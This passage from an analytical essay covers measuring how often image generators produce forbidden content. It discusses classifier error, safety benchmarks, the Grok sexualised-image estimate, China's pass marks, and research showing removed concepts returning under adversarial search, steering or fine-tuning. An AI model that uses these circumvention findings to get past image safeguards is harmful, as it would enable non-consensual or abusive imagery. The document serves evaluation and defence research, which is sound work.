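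| 3,000 images, no hits | Upper bound if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 prompts, 1 image each | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 prompts, 3 images each | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.20% |
| 300 prompts, 10 images each | 0.10% | 0.19% | 0.55% |
| 100 prompts, 30 images each | 0.10% | 0.39% | 1.5% |

The examiner doesn't know $\rho$ and can't estimate it from a run without hits, since there is no variation to measure. They could borrow a value from a similar concept that the service does depict, perhaps cigars, but that would be a guess. Treating each prompt as one trial gives a cruder bound that doesn't require $\rho$. None of the 100 prompts gave a hit, so with 95% confidence at most about 3% of prompts like these would give one within 30 images. The hit rate per image can't be higher than that either.

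The table supports using many prompts with few images each, which is right for estimating an average. But one image per prompt can't show whether a hit is reproducible, as the EU's test requires. A reasonable compromise might be 1,000 prompts with three images each, then fifty more images for every prompt that produced a hit.

None of these bounds covers prompts unlike the ones in the sample. If every prompt was in English, 3,000 clean images give no bound for prompts in Polish. The mathematics treats the prompts as a random draw from some population, but examiners usually write them themselves or have a language model write them. Strictly speaking, the bound then applies only to the prompts that the same examiner would have gone on to write.

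It also fails for users who are looking for a way through. Suppose one wording in a thousand reliably produces a forbidden picture. A test with 100 random wordings misses all of them about 90% of the time. A thousand users who each try ten wordings make 10,000 attempts and should find about ten that work. Once somebody posts one of those, the old average no longer describes what the service produces. (All of this assumes, too, that the service treats an examiner like any other customer.)

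### When the judge is wrong

Few people want to look at 3,000 pictures, so a classifier usually does the judging. Its sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of real hits that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean images that it leaves alone. If the true rate is $p$, the share of images it flags is

$$q = p\,\mathrm{Se} + (1-p)(1-\mathrm{Sp})$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}$$

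Suppose a classifier that detects cigarettes has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and flags 75 of 3,000 images, or 2.5%. The true rate is 0.005 / 0.88, or about 0.6%. Of the 75 flagged images, about 15 contain a cigarette and about 60 contain objects such as chalk or lollipop sticks. An examiner who reported 2.5% would overstate the true rate about fourfold.

The correction is only as accurate as the specificity estimate it uses. If the true specificity is 97.5% instead of 98%, the same 75 flags are consistent with no cigarettes at all. If it is 99%, the corrected rate is 1.7%. Estimating specificity that precisely takes thousands of clean test images, and published tests often use far fewer. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.00% for several classifiers, measured on 200 harmless images. By the rule of three, the real rate could be as high as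 1.5%. That is precise enough for ranking classifiers, which was the purpose, but not for correcting a failure rate of 1%.

An easier fix is to have people check the flagged images. Checking 75 pictures takes less than an hour and removes the false flags, but it doesn't catch the misses. To estimate those, somebody also has to check unflagged images. If they check 500 and find no hits, up to 0.6% of the unflagged images could still be hits, which is as large as the rate the examiner was trying to measure.

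False flags distort the prompt rate most. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of clean images and its errors are independent, ten clean images from one prompt will produce at least one flag 18% of the time. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering* counts an image as unsafe if either of two classifiers flags it, which catches more unsafe images but adds the false flags of both.

A clean result is weaker evidence when the classifier's sensitivity is low. If the classifier flags nothing in 3,000 independent images, the upper bound on the true rate is 0.1% divided by the sensitivity. At 90% sensitivity, the bound is about 0.11%. Zhu and colleagues measured sensitivities from 44% down to 1.6% for dedicated safety classifiers, which would raise the bound to between about 0.23% and 6%.

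### How good the classifiers are

The most detailed comparison of classifiers, *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), is getting old. It labelled about 10,000 real and AI-generated images in 11 categories of unsafe content and ran eight classifiers on them. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of unsafe images caught, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4V, a general-purpose vision model, scored highest overall, at 0.71. On sexual images it scored 0.85, while NudeNet, a small nudity detector that researchers often use, scored 0.62.

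Several classifiers did worse on generated pictures than on photographs. On sexual images, Stable Diffusion's own filter scored 0.83 for photographs and 0.73 for generated pictures. Qu and colleagues attribute part of the drop to painterly styles and grids of small pictures, which are common in generated images but rare in the photographs developers trained the classifiers on. An examiner can't assume that a classifier will be as accurate on generated pictures as it was on photographs.

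An F1 score also can't be used to correct a rate, because it combines the two kinds of error. Qu and colleagues report that, for images in the hate category, the classifier Q16 wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe images and missed 30.6% of the hateful ones. At that false-positive rate, it would flag about 500 out of 3,000 images from a generator that never made a hateful picture. The real figure would probably be lower, because Qu and colleagues found their images by searching for unsafe keywords, which makes their safe images harder to judge than most.

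The three people who labelled the images, all authors of the paper, didn't agree very well either. They scored 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A better classifier won't settle disagreements about what counts as a hit, so the examiner still has to write down a definition, for example of what counts as a cigarette.

More recent tests show that stronger models help, but the instructions matter about as much. Zhu and colleagues tested classifiers on 500 generated images that people had confirmed could be used for harm, such as forged records and dangerous instructions. The five dedicated safety classifiers caught between 1.6% and 44%. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% with a general safety policy, and 90.8% when the researchers had it check specific conditions one at a time (whether the relevant content is there, whether the harm is substantial, and whether the picture supports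 it).

Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, compared automated moderation tools with human judgements of 1,500 images. The tools were usually right when they flagged something but missed a lot of harmful material (high precision, low recall), especially stereotypes and hate. An examiner who relied on such tools would tend to underestimate the rate of harmful output.

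Some facts that matter legally, such as consent, aren't visible in the picture. A classifier can estimate how old somebody looks, but if the person is real, their actual age is what matters, and even a very good classifier will misjudge a sixteen-year-old who looks twenty-five. An invented person has no real age. An examiner also can't tell a nude picture of a private individual from one of an invented person without a photograph to compare it with. The design of the test has to establish these facts, as with the adult volunteers for the try-on app.

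Even for less personal questions, it helps to give the judge more than the picture. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had three vision models vote on each image. They also gave the models the prompt, because a picture that breaches someone's privacy or discriminates can look harmless without the prompt.

### What recent benchmarks found

A benchmark tests many systems with the same set of prompts. In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe an older set, I2P, as raw prompts without quality control. Their own benchmark has 2,669 prompts: 1,787 for toxic content, 646 for privacy and 236 for fairness. Most come from public collections of prompts for image and video generators. They tested 15 open models and used their own classifier, ImageGuard, to judge the images.

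On the toxic-content prompts, the share of safe images ranged from 36% for Vila-u to 83% for Stable Diffusion XL. Newer models weren't reliably safer. Stable Diffusion 3 scored 60% on those prompts and 34% on the privacy prompts, where the older XL scored 67%.

Differences that large are not sampling error, but a three-point gap between two models on violence could be. Li and colleagues used only about 300 prompts for each type of harm, and with one image per prompt, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six points either way. ImageGuard's errors add more uncertainty. It scored an F1 of 0.78 on toxic images from its makers' own test set and 0.68 on UnsafeBench, and Zhu and colleagues found that it caught only a fifth of their harmful images.

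A system that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score, so Cheng and colleagues test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Their test set, OVERT, has 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky, such as one for a fireworks tutorial set in Minecraft, and 1,785 harmful ones. The results below come from the harmful prompts and a subset of 1,800 harmless ones. The last column is the share of harmful prompts that produced a harmful image, so it estimates $r$.

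| System | Refused harmless prompts | Refused harmful prompts | Returned a harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, web | 51.7% | 76.3% | 17.5% |
| DALL·E 3, programming interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 32.6% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 37.8% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 80.5% |

Safer systems mostly refused more harmless requests as well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across systems and categories. But for illegal activities, FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts and 58.4% of the harmful ones, and the web version of DALL·E 3 also refused a larger share of the harmless prompts. Those filters may have been reacting more to the wording of the prompts than to what the picture would show.

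The two rows for DALL·E 3 differ a great deal, although OpenAI supplied both routes to the model. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the filter settings were stricter on the web. An examiner who tested only one route and reported the result for "DALL·E 3" would have misled readers about the other.

Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused, so the 51.7% is the failure rate on a deliberately difficult $D$, not on ordinary requests. They also had to define refusal differently for each system, as an error message for one and a blacked-out picture for another.

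The systems tested in OVERT are now old. Zhu and colleagues tested 11 current ones, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Grok Imagine Image 2.0, on 669 prompts for pictures that could help someone do harm or deceive people. On average, the systems refused 2.45% of the prompts. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38% (36 prompts). Three AI models graded each image from 1 to 5 on how fully it fulfilled the harmful request, and 94.6% of GPT Image 2's images scored above 4. Human ratings of 300 images agreed closely with the automatic grades.

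The 2.45% figure and the 76.3% in the table come from prompts that ask for different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that safeguards have collapsed. A system that refuses nearly every request for nudity may have no rule about convincing fake records, and the images that Zhu and colleagues collected often contain nothing that a filter for nudity or gore would detect.

Other tests switch the safeguards off and so estimate $m$, how often the model itself depicts the content. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested five open models this way, some of which users had retrained on explicit material. People judged 89.2% of the images for gore prompts to be harmful, 47.6% for sexual prompts and 34.5% for self-harm prompts. *InGuard* used an AI judge and reports similar figures for its five models, with 72% to 91% for gore and 31% to 77% for pornography.

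The judge also flagged between 0.03% and 3.2% of the images made from the test's harmless prompts. Those images may have been flagged wrongly or may really have been gory or pornographic, and the test had no independent check to distinguish the two. If the false-flag rate were 3.2% and only 1% of images really were gory or pornographic, false flags could outnumber correct ones by about three to one.

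### Counting what Grok had already made

In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated how often Grok, the chatbot on X, made sexualised images. It used images that Grok had already made, so it didn't need prompts of its own. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated over 11 days from 29 December. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that makes 3,002,712 sexualised images, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

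The sample is large enough that the 95% margin on the 65% figure is only about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images either way. The margin from classifier error is about ten times as large. CCDH put the classifier's F1 score at 95%. The estimate is right if false flags and misses happened to balance, but an F1 of 95% is also compatible with 91% precision and 99.5% recall, or the reverse, so the true total could be anywhere from about 2.7 to 3.3 million. News reports gave neither margin.

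Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* gives an estimate of 23,338 sexualized images of children, which implies about 101 in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Because such images are so rare, a classifier that wrongly flagged just half a percent of the other images would produce about a hundred false flags. The estimate's reliability therefore depends on how well people check each flagged image. Still, even the low end of the range is appalling, and no plausible correction would make the problem minor.

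CCDH counted a broader range of images than the EU ban covers. Its definition included people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, while the ban requires intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. CCDH also did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) nonetheless describes all 3 million as non-consensual. Many of them surely were, but the sample can't show how many.

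*The New York Times* gave a lower estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. heise's *Analyses* presents the two estimates as a range of two to three million, but CCDH also counted images of men and children, and covered a longer period. The daily averages are about 200,000 for the *Times* and 273,000 for CCDH, close enough that the two estimates support each other reasonably well.

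The 65% is a share of the images Grok made, so it leaves out refused requests. If Grok had refused half of the requests that led to sexualised images and nothing else had changed, the number of those images would have halved, but the share would have fallen only from 65% to 48%. The share also depends on what users wanted that week. If they had lost interest in sexualised images, it would have fallen without any change to Grok.

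On the other hand, CCDH had a sample of what real users asked for, which no prompt test can provide. The sample shows that people got these pictures in ordinary use and in huge numbers, so X could hardly argue that the examiner's prompts were far-fetched. The method works only where the pictures are public. When a service delivers images privately, the operator has the records and an outsider has to send prompts instead.

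The result also goes out of date quickly. X limited the feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January and restricted it further on 14 January, while the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress pictures of real people. An examiner would have to sample each route again after each change to find out whether the restrictions worked.

### China's pass marks

China has set an acceptable failure rate for generative AI, while EU law has not. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets safety requirements for generative AI services. The standard (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers text, images, audio and video. At least 90% of what a model generates in the test must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from subversion and pornography to the unauthorised use of someone's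 likeness.

An appendix describes how to test this. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it monthly. A tester draws at least 1,000 of them at random and has people judge the answers, then does the same with keywords or classifiers. Two more banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals, one with questions the model should refuse and one with questions it should answer. The tester draws at least 300 questions from each, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The appendix is "for reference", but the main text requires the 90%.

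A thousand questions are enough to apply a 90% pass mark fairly. A model with a true failure rate of 8% would pass about 99% of the time, and one with 12% only about 3% of the time. The weakness is the lenient mark, which allows 100 failures in 1,000 questions. It is stricter than it looks because it applies to what the model produces before any filtering, so it limits $m$, whereas the EU's test is mostly about $r$. On OpenAI's own test prompts, ChatGPT Images 2.0 would have failed in its ordinary mode, with a 22.0% failure rate, and passed in thinking mode, with 6.7%.

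The standard also sets no minimum number of questions about images. Every question bank has to cover each kind of output a service offers, but the bank for a chatbot that also generates images could have 1,950 text questions and 50 image questions. The chatbot could then fail every image question and still score 97.5% by passing all the text questions.

A model can also get a high overall score while failing every sampled question on a single risk. Pornography shares one item on the list with violence and obscenity, and that item needs at least 50 questions. If a bank of 2,000 contained only those 50, about 25 would end up in the sample of 1,000. A model that produced forbidden pictures for all 25 would lose 2.5 points. Unauthorised likeness needs only 20 questions, about ten of which would be sampled, so a model could fail all of those too and still score well above 90%.

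The refusal marks look much stricter, but how hard they are to meet depends on the questions. None of the systems Cheng and colleagues tested refused close to 95% of harmful prompts, and only Stable Diffusion 3.5, which refused almost nothing, stayed below 5% on harmless ones. Chinese services may pass because they are better or because their questions are easier, and an outsider can't tell which from the score, since providers write the question banks. The standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. If they use the same questions for both steps, a good score may show only that the model has learned those questions.

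A separate pass mark for each risk would fix the averaging problem, but the question banks would have to be larger. If a model passes all twenty questions on a risk, its failure rate for that risk could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 10%, a tester needs 29 passes in a row.

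## Telling a refusal from an inability

Twenty-nine passes in a row put an upper limit on a model's failure rate, but they can't distinguish a model that declines to draw something from one that can't draw it. The difference matters when predicting what the system will do after the operator changes a setting or a user changes the model.

Suppose three companies sell image generation services to schools, and none of the services ever returns a picture of a cigarette. The first company's model draws cigarettes well, but a filter blocks them, and an employee can quickly switch that filter off. The second company used concept removal, so its model no longer draws cigarettes, but further training may restore the ability. The third company trained its model only on pictures without cigarettes. That model has no lost ability to recover, but it has probably learned to draw white paper, thin tubes,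 smoke and glowing embers, and a patient user may get it to combine them.

Once the filters are off and any refusal training is undone, only the filtered model draws cigarettes on request. Telling a removed concept from one the model never learned is harder, because both models fail when asked. The best evidence comes from training both a little further on pictures without cigarettes. If one then draws a cigarette, it almost certainly held the information already, because the new pictures didn't supply it.

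| Test | Filter in front of a capable model | Concept removed | Concept never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask with the filters off | Appears | Mostly absent | Absent, unless the model can assemble it |
| Train further on unrelated pictures | Still appears | Sometimes returns | Should stay absent |
| Train further on pictures of the concept | Still appears | Returns, often quickly | Appears once the model has learned it |

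Training on pictures of cigarettes is weaker evidence, because it would eventually teach almost any model to draw them. It becomes informative if the examiner also trains a similar model that never learned the concept and compares how fast the two improve.

### Abilities that prompts don't bring out

A model can fail at every prompt for a concept and still be able to depict it. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) studies this gap using small models trained on fully controlled data. It defines the reachability of a combination of concepts as the share of images made by a given method that contain that combination. The same combination can therefore have a different reachability by prompting than by another method.

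Their training pictures show two shapes on a black background, one partly hiding the other, with captions like "a red triangle behind a green square". There are three shapes and three colours, and the two shapes in a picture never share a colour. That makes 54 combinations, with 1,000 pictures of each.

The alternative to prompting is steering, which adds a fixed vector $v$ to the model's activations while it generates. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues added it either to the encoded prompt or at the bottleneck, the narrowest layer of the denoising network. To find $v$, they took pictures of the target combination and minimised

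$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y, v)\|^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise they added, $y$ is the prompt and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. This is the ordinary training loss, except that the model's parameters stay frozen and only $v$ changes.

On the balanced data, prompting and steering the encoded prompt both reached the target more than 90% of the time. The researchers then damaged the training data in three ways. First they made one concept scarce, such as a red shape at the back. Reachability declined slowly until the concept appeared in about 1% of the pictures (about 540), then dropped sharply, which they describe as a phase transition. When every square in the training pictures was at the back, prompting for one in front failed, but steering the encoded prompt still worked more than half the time.

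Next they left details out of the captions. A model trained on thousands of red shapes, but never with the word "red", got the colour right about as often as it would by chance. Steering helped less here. When the captions included fewer than two of the four details, average reachability fell below 30%, although all the pictures were still in the training data.

In the final experiment, the back shape in the data was blue if and only if it was a circle. Prompts couldn't separate colour from shape, while steering did so moderately well. Adding some blue triangles and squares to the data made those easier to generate, and also tended to help with circles in other colours.

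An examiner who could only prompt these models would have concluded that some could not draw things that steering produced half the time. But steering is imperfect evidence, because the vector comes from pictures of the target and part of the success may be due to information the tester supplied. The 1% threshold comes from tests on coloured shapes. A test on photographs of celebrities, with hats as one of the concepts, also found a sharp drop below some threshold, but there is no reason to expect the same percentage in a model trained on billions of pictures, where 1% is tens of millions.

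Earlier experiments help explain why the drop is so sharp. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa et al., 2023) found that a model's success on a combination depends on the product of its success rates on the parts. A model that gets each of four details right half the time gets all four right in about 6% of pictures. At 95% for each detail, it gets all four right in 81%. A modest improvement on the parts can therefore look like a new ability suddenly appearing. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park et al., 2024) showed, by intervening on a model's internals, that the model can acquire an ability during training before ordinary prompts bring it out. The paper called this a gap between competence and performance.

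### What concept removal changes

Concept removal starts from a model that has already learned the concept. Many methods fine-tune the denoising network. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) trains it to move away from the concept when the prompt names it. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) reports that many later methods reuse ESD's training loss. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) involves no training. It calculates new values for the parameters that connect words to the picture, so that "cigarette" might produce a pencil. Those parameters are in the cross-attention layers of older models and in the layer where the text enters newer ones such as FLUX.

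Other methods act before the denoising network runs. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) presents a method that changes the text encoder, and also describes SAFREE, which alters the encoded prompt each time the model runs. Still other methods prune parts of the network or suppress features of a sparse autoencoder during generation.

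*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) divides the results of concept erasure into avoidance and destruction. In avoidance, the prompt no longer guides the model to the concept, but the model could still depict it. Only destruction, which makes the model unlikely to produce the concept by any route, comes close to an inability.

The usual measurements can't distinguish a refusal from an inability. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), for example, generates 100 images of the removed concept and reports the share in which a detector finds it. Even if the detector finds it in none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. The paper also checks for damage by comparing images from the edited and original models, including one for each of 5,000 captions of everyday scenes.

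To test object removal, *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) uses ten standard categories, including churches, golf balls and cassette players, and counts how often an image classifier's top prediction is the removed object. If a picture shows a garbage truck in front of a church, the top prediction may be the truck, in which case the test counts the church as removed.

Lu and colleagues went further and tested seven concept removal methods on ten objects and three art styles. People who look for a way around concept removal often find one. The middle column below shows the result of the more successful of two such searches. All figures are the share of images in which a classifier recognised the concept.

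| Method | Removed concept, plain prompts | Removed concept, deliberate search | Unrelated concepts, plain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD, whole network | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |

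On plain prompts the methods perform almost equally well, and a company could truthfully report a success rate above 95% for any of them. Under the search, they differ by a factor of ten. The methods that held up best also did the most damage elsewhere, so a company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to choose a weaker one.

Some of the other tests are harder to interpret. When Lu and colleagues gave the edited models part of a picture to complete, a classifier recognised the object in 62% to 69% of the results, compared with 78% for the original model. But the classifier judged the whole picture, including the part the testers had supplied, so a model unable to generate a golf ball could still score well by adding grass around two-thirds of one.

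In another test, the original model did the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model did the rest. STEREO's rate rose to 21%, while gradient ascent's stayed at 3%. The original model had presumably settled much of the layout by then, so STEREO's result may reflect those first steps as much as the edited model. Lu and colleagues tested 13 concepts, all of them things or styles. They left out acts, relationships and abstract ideas such as violence, which are closer to what the law forbids.

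In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of original and edited models for six removal methods and 13 concepts, then added a small part of the original's response to the edited model during generation. Cats reappeared in 10% to 81% of test images depending on the method, and bicycles in 81% to 100%. A detector found nudity in 48% to 77%. Random additions of the same size mostly produced rates near zero, so the effect depended on the direction of the addition and not just on disturbing the model.

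In the same tests, Van Gogh's style reappeared in at most 15% of images, and Monet's never did. Seurat's dots reappeared in 55% to 94%, perhaps because a texture is easier to restore than a whole style. Shi and colleagues warn that some of the images their detector accepted contained only textures or parts. They tried two ways of choosing where to intervene, and their main results give the better outcome for each case, so the rates somewhat overstate how well the test works. They also stress that the added direction carries information from the original model, and that a failure applies only to the direction and strength they tried.

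*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) supports that caution about failures with an experiment on the same art style and some of the same removal methods. After 100 steps of further training on Van Gogh pictures, one picture per step, a detector found the style in 81.5% to 98.5% of images from models edited with ESD, UCE and two other methods. With AdvUnlearn, the figure was only 27.5%. An examiner who had stopped after the activation test would have concluded that the Van Gogh style was mostly gone.

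### Concepts that return by accident

*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) interprets quick recovery as a sign that removal usually suppresses a concept and leaves most of it in place. That may well be right, but training on Van Gogh pictures also teaches the model about Van Gogh. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Unstable Unlearning*. They removed concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven methods and then fine-tuned the models on other things, as a developer might in an ordinary update. After removing 100 celebrities, for instance, they trained on pictures of different celebrities.

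| Method | Removed celebrities, before → after | Removed objects, before → after | Unsafe content, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

After EraseDiff removed a hundred celebrities from the model, the measured rate at which it depicted them was 0.0%, so the model would have passed almost any output test for them. The faces came back after an update on pictures of other people. Those pictures can't have taught the model the hundred faces, so most of what it needed to depict them must have survived the removal. The developer who ran the update would have had no reason to expect the faces to return.

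A removed concept sometimes reappears even when nobody asks for it. After MACE removed cars from a model and the researchers fine-tuned it on unrelated objects, a prompt for an airplane produced a car. Three other methods had the same fault in at least one of the object tests.

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified linear model. Removal moves the model's parameters in certain directions, and later training moves them again. In their analysis, the later training always undoes part of the removal unless the two movements are exactly at right angles. Even a small overlap between them can have a large effect where changing the parameters barely affects the training loss. Real networks are not linear, so the analysis helps explain why removed content could return but can't predict how much will.

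UCE did worst under deliberate search in Lu and colleagues' tests and best here. Its stability on unsafe content doesn't count in its favor, though, because about 65% of those images were unsafe even before the fine-tuning. It also failed after training on Van Gogh pictures. Any ranking of removal methods therefore has to specify what they must withstand. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) argues for measuring what capacity remains inside the model instead of testing only its interface. Auditors should at least repeat their tests after every update, including updates unrelated to the removed concept.

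### Would the training data settle it?

Keeping a concept out of the training data seems to avoid these problems, because the model never learns anything that could be brought back. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how well this works. Removing only illegal pictures isn't enough, since a model that has learned about children and about adult sexual content may combine them. Child safety organisations therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any training set that contains adult sexual content, and several large companies have pledged to follow this advice.

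Creţu and colleagues define security as a game. A person may adapt the model or leave it alone, then chooses a way of prompting, and wins if the resulting image has the properties they want. If each attempt wins with probability $r$, then $Q_\alpha$ is the smallest number of attempts $n$ for which the chance of at least one win, $1-(1-r)^n$, reaches $\alpha$. The model counts as secure against this person if

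$$t_1 + t_2\,Q_\alpha \ge t_{\max}$$

where $t_1$ is the time it takes to adapt the model, $t_2$ the time to make and judge one image, and $t_{\max}$ a period so long that the person would give up. They suggest twenty years as an example. At ten seconds an image, that allows about 63 million attempts, so at $\alpha = 95\%$ success would have to be rarer than about one in 21 million. Even this standard is less strict than it sounds, because a thousand machines working together would get through twenty years of attempts in about a week.

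The researchers couldn't lawfully test the real concept, so they used a harmless proxy, a child wearing glasses. They evaluated more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. The best one caught 93.9% of the pictures with children and wrongly flagged 35% of those without. After they filtered two datasets with it, an estimated 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller one and about 519,000 in the larger, or roughly 0.6% and 2% of the remaining pictures. These shares are close to the level at which Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' shapes became unreachable, though the comparison is loose.

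They then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data and had people judge the images. The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts to have a 95% chance of producing a child with glasses, only a few more than the unfiltered models. Twelve attempts corresponds to a success rate of 22% to 24% per image. Raters judged the children from the filtered models to be about seven years older on average than those from the unfiltered models, so filtering changed how old the children looked more than whether the model could draw a child with glasses. After further training, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones.

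Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps the weights private and none when it publishes them. Their success criterion was generous, since they counted a rater's yes even when the rater was only slightly confident, and a stricter one would have raised the number of attempts needed. But their models were small. They expect, but didn't test, that larger models would be easier to misuse, because the filter would miss more pictures and the models would generalise better.

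To find out what perfect filtering would achieve, the researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a green cat-like Pokémon that was certainly absent from the training data because it first appeared after the model's release. About a hundred attempts, some with detailed descriptions, produced no Sprigatito. After further training on 200 pictures of it, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images, although the researchers mention no training picture of it with glasses.

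This experiment shows that a concept's absence from the training data can leave a model unable to depict it through prompting alone, even when the model has learned about cats, leaves and the colour green. It also provides a baseline for tests of concept removal, because here the further training must have supplied the concept. If a removed concept takes as much training to restore as Sprigatito took to learn, it is gone for practical purposes, but if it takes a tenth as much, it was probably still in the model.

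The training data would therefore settle fewer cases than one might hope. A complete search that found no cigarettes would make an inability more likely, but detectors miss things. Finding thousands of cigarettes wouldn't prove an ability if no caption mentioned them. The search would also have to cover the training data for every component. Developers commonly train only the denoising network from scratch and use a ready-made text encoder, as Creţu and colleagues did, so the encoder may have learned about cigarettes from data the company never had.

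Much broader filtering does seem to stop prompts from producing the filtered content. Creţu and colleagues report that OpenAI trained an earlier model, GLIDE, without any pictures of people and could not get it to draw a person. Few customers would pay for such a model. Even filtering out just children made playgrounds harder to generate on one of the two datasets.

### When a harmless proxy is good enough

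A result on a proxy can at best help estimate $m$, how often the model itself depicts the concept, and not $b$, the share that the safeguards block. A filter for sexual content, for example, should not block a picture of glasses, so testing with glasses doesn't measure how often that filter blocks sexual content.

For the model itself, the proxy should resemble the real concept in the ways that affect reachability. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' results suggest comparing how often the parts occur in the training data, whether captions name them, and whether they usually occur together. Glasses may make the proxy easier to generate than the real concept, because many ordinary photographs show children wearing them. Creţu and colleagues add that their proxy is limited because their pictures show faces and mostly clothed people, while the real material is more complex, and that they can't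 check how well the proxy predicts results for that material because doing so would be a crime.

The proxy should also be the same kind of thing as the real concept. After unrelated fine-tuning, celebrities removed with MACE came back in 39% of images, but objects in only 3%. Someone who used trucks as a proxy for faces would have greatly underestimated how often the faces came back.

Two proxies are better than one if the examiner can argue that one is easier to depict than the real concept and the other is harder. A model probably can't depict the real concept if it fails at the easier proxy, and probably can if it succeeds at the harder one. If it succeeds only at the easier one, the result is inconclusive. Ranking concepts by difficulty takes judgement, but examiners can practise on lawful cases, for instance by predicting how well a model depicts cigarettes from how well it depicts pencils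 and lollipops, then checking. A proxy that predicts badly in lawful cases deserves little trust in cases nobody can check.

For intimate pictures of adults, a consenting volunteer's photograph is a much closer proxy for a photograph of someone who did not consent, since the model has no information about who agreed. It is a less close proxy when that person is famous, because the model may have learned their face from thousands of pictures and the filter may have a list of names.

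### A definition that somebody can test

An examiner could call a model unable to depict X, relative to a budget, if a user who uses the whole budget has at most a small chance $\delta$ of getting a picture of X. The budget specifies the number of queries $n$, the level of access, and the further training allowed, including how long it takes and whether the training pictures contain X. The budget has to limit training because nearly any model will depict X if users can train it without limit.

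Each method within the budget, meaning a way of prompting together with any further training, has its own success rate. The examiner tests each one and computes an upper bound $u$ on its rate. The model passes if, for every method tested,

$$1-(1-u)^n \le \delta$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 5\%$, $u$ must be below about 0.005%. To establish that with 95% confidence, the examiner needs about 58,000 independent images with no hits, and more if many come from the same prompt. The same ratio holds for any large $n$, so certifying a model against a user takes about 58 times as many images as the user gets. This is feasible for a thousand queries but not for the 63 million in the twenty-year example. The result covers only the methods that the examiner tried, so the report should list them.

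The same model can pass the test with one budget and fail with another. UCE might pass the test for celebrities if the budget allows only plain prompts or unrelated training, and fail once it allows training on pictures of them. A model whose weights are public will probably fail under every budget that includes an hour of training on X, as happened with the Pokémon.

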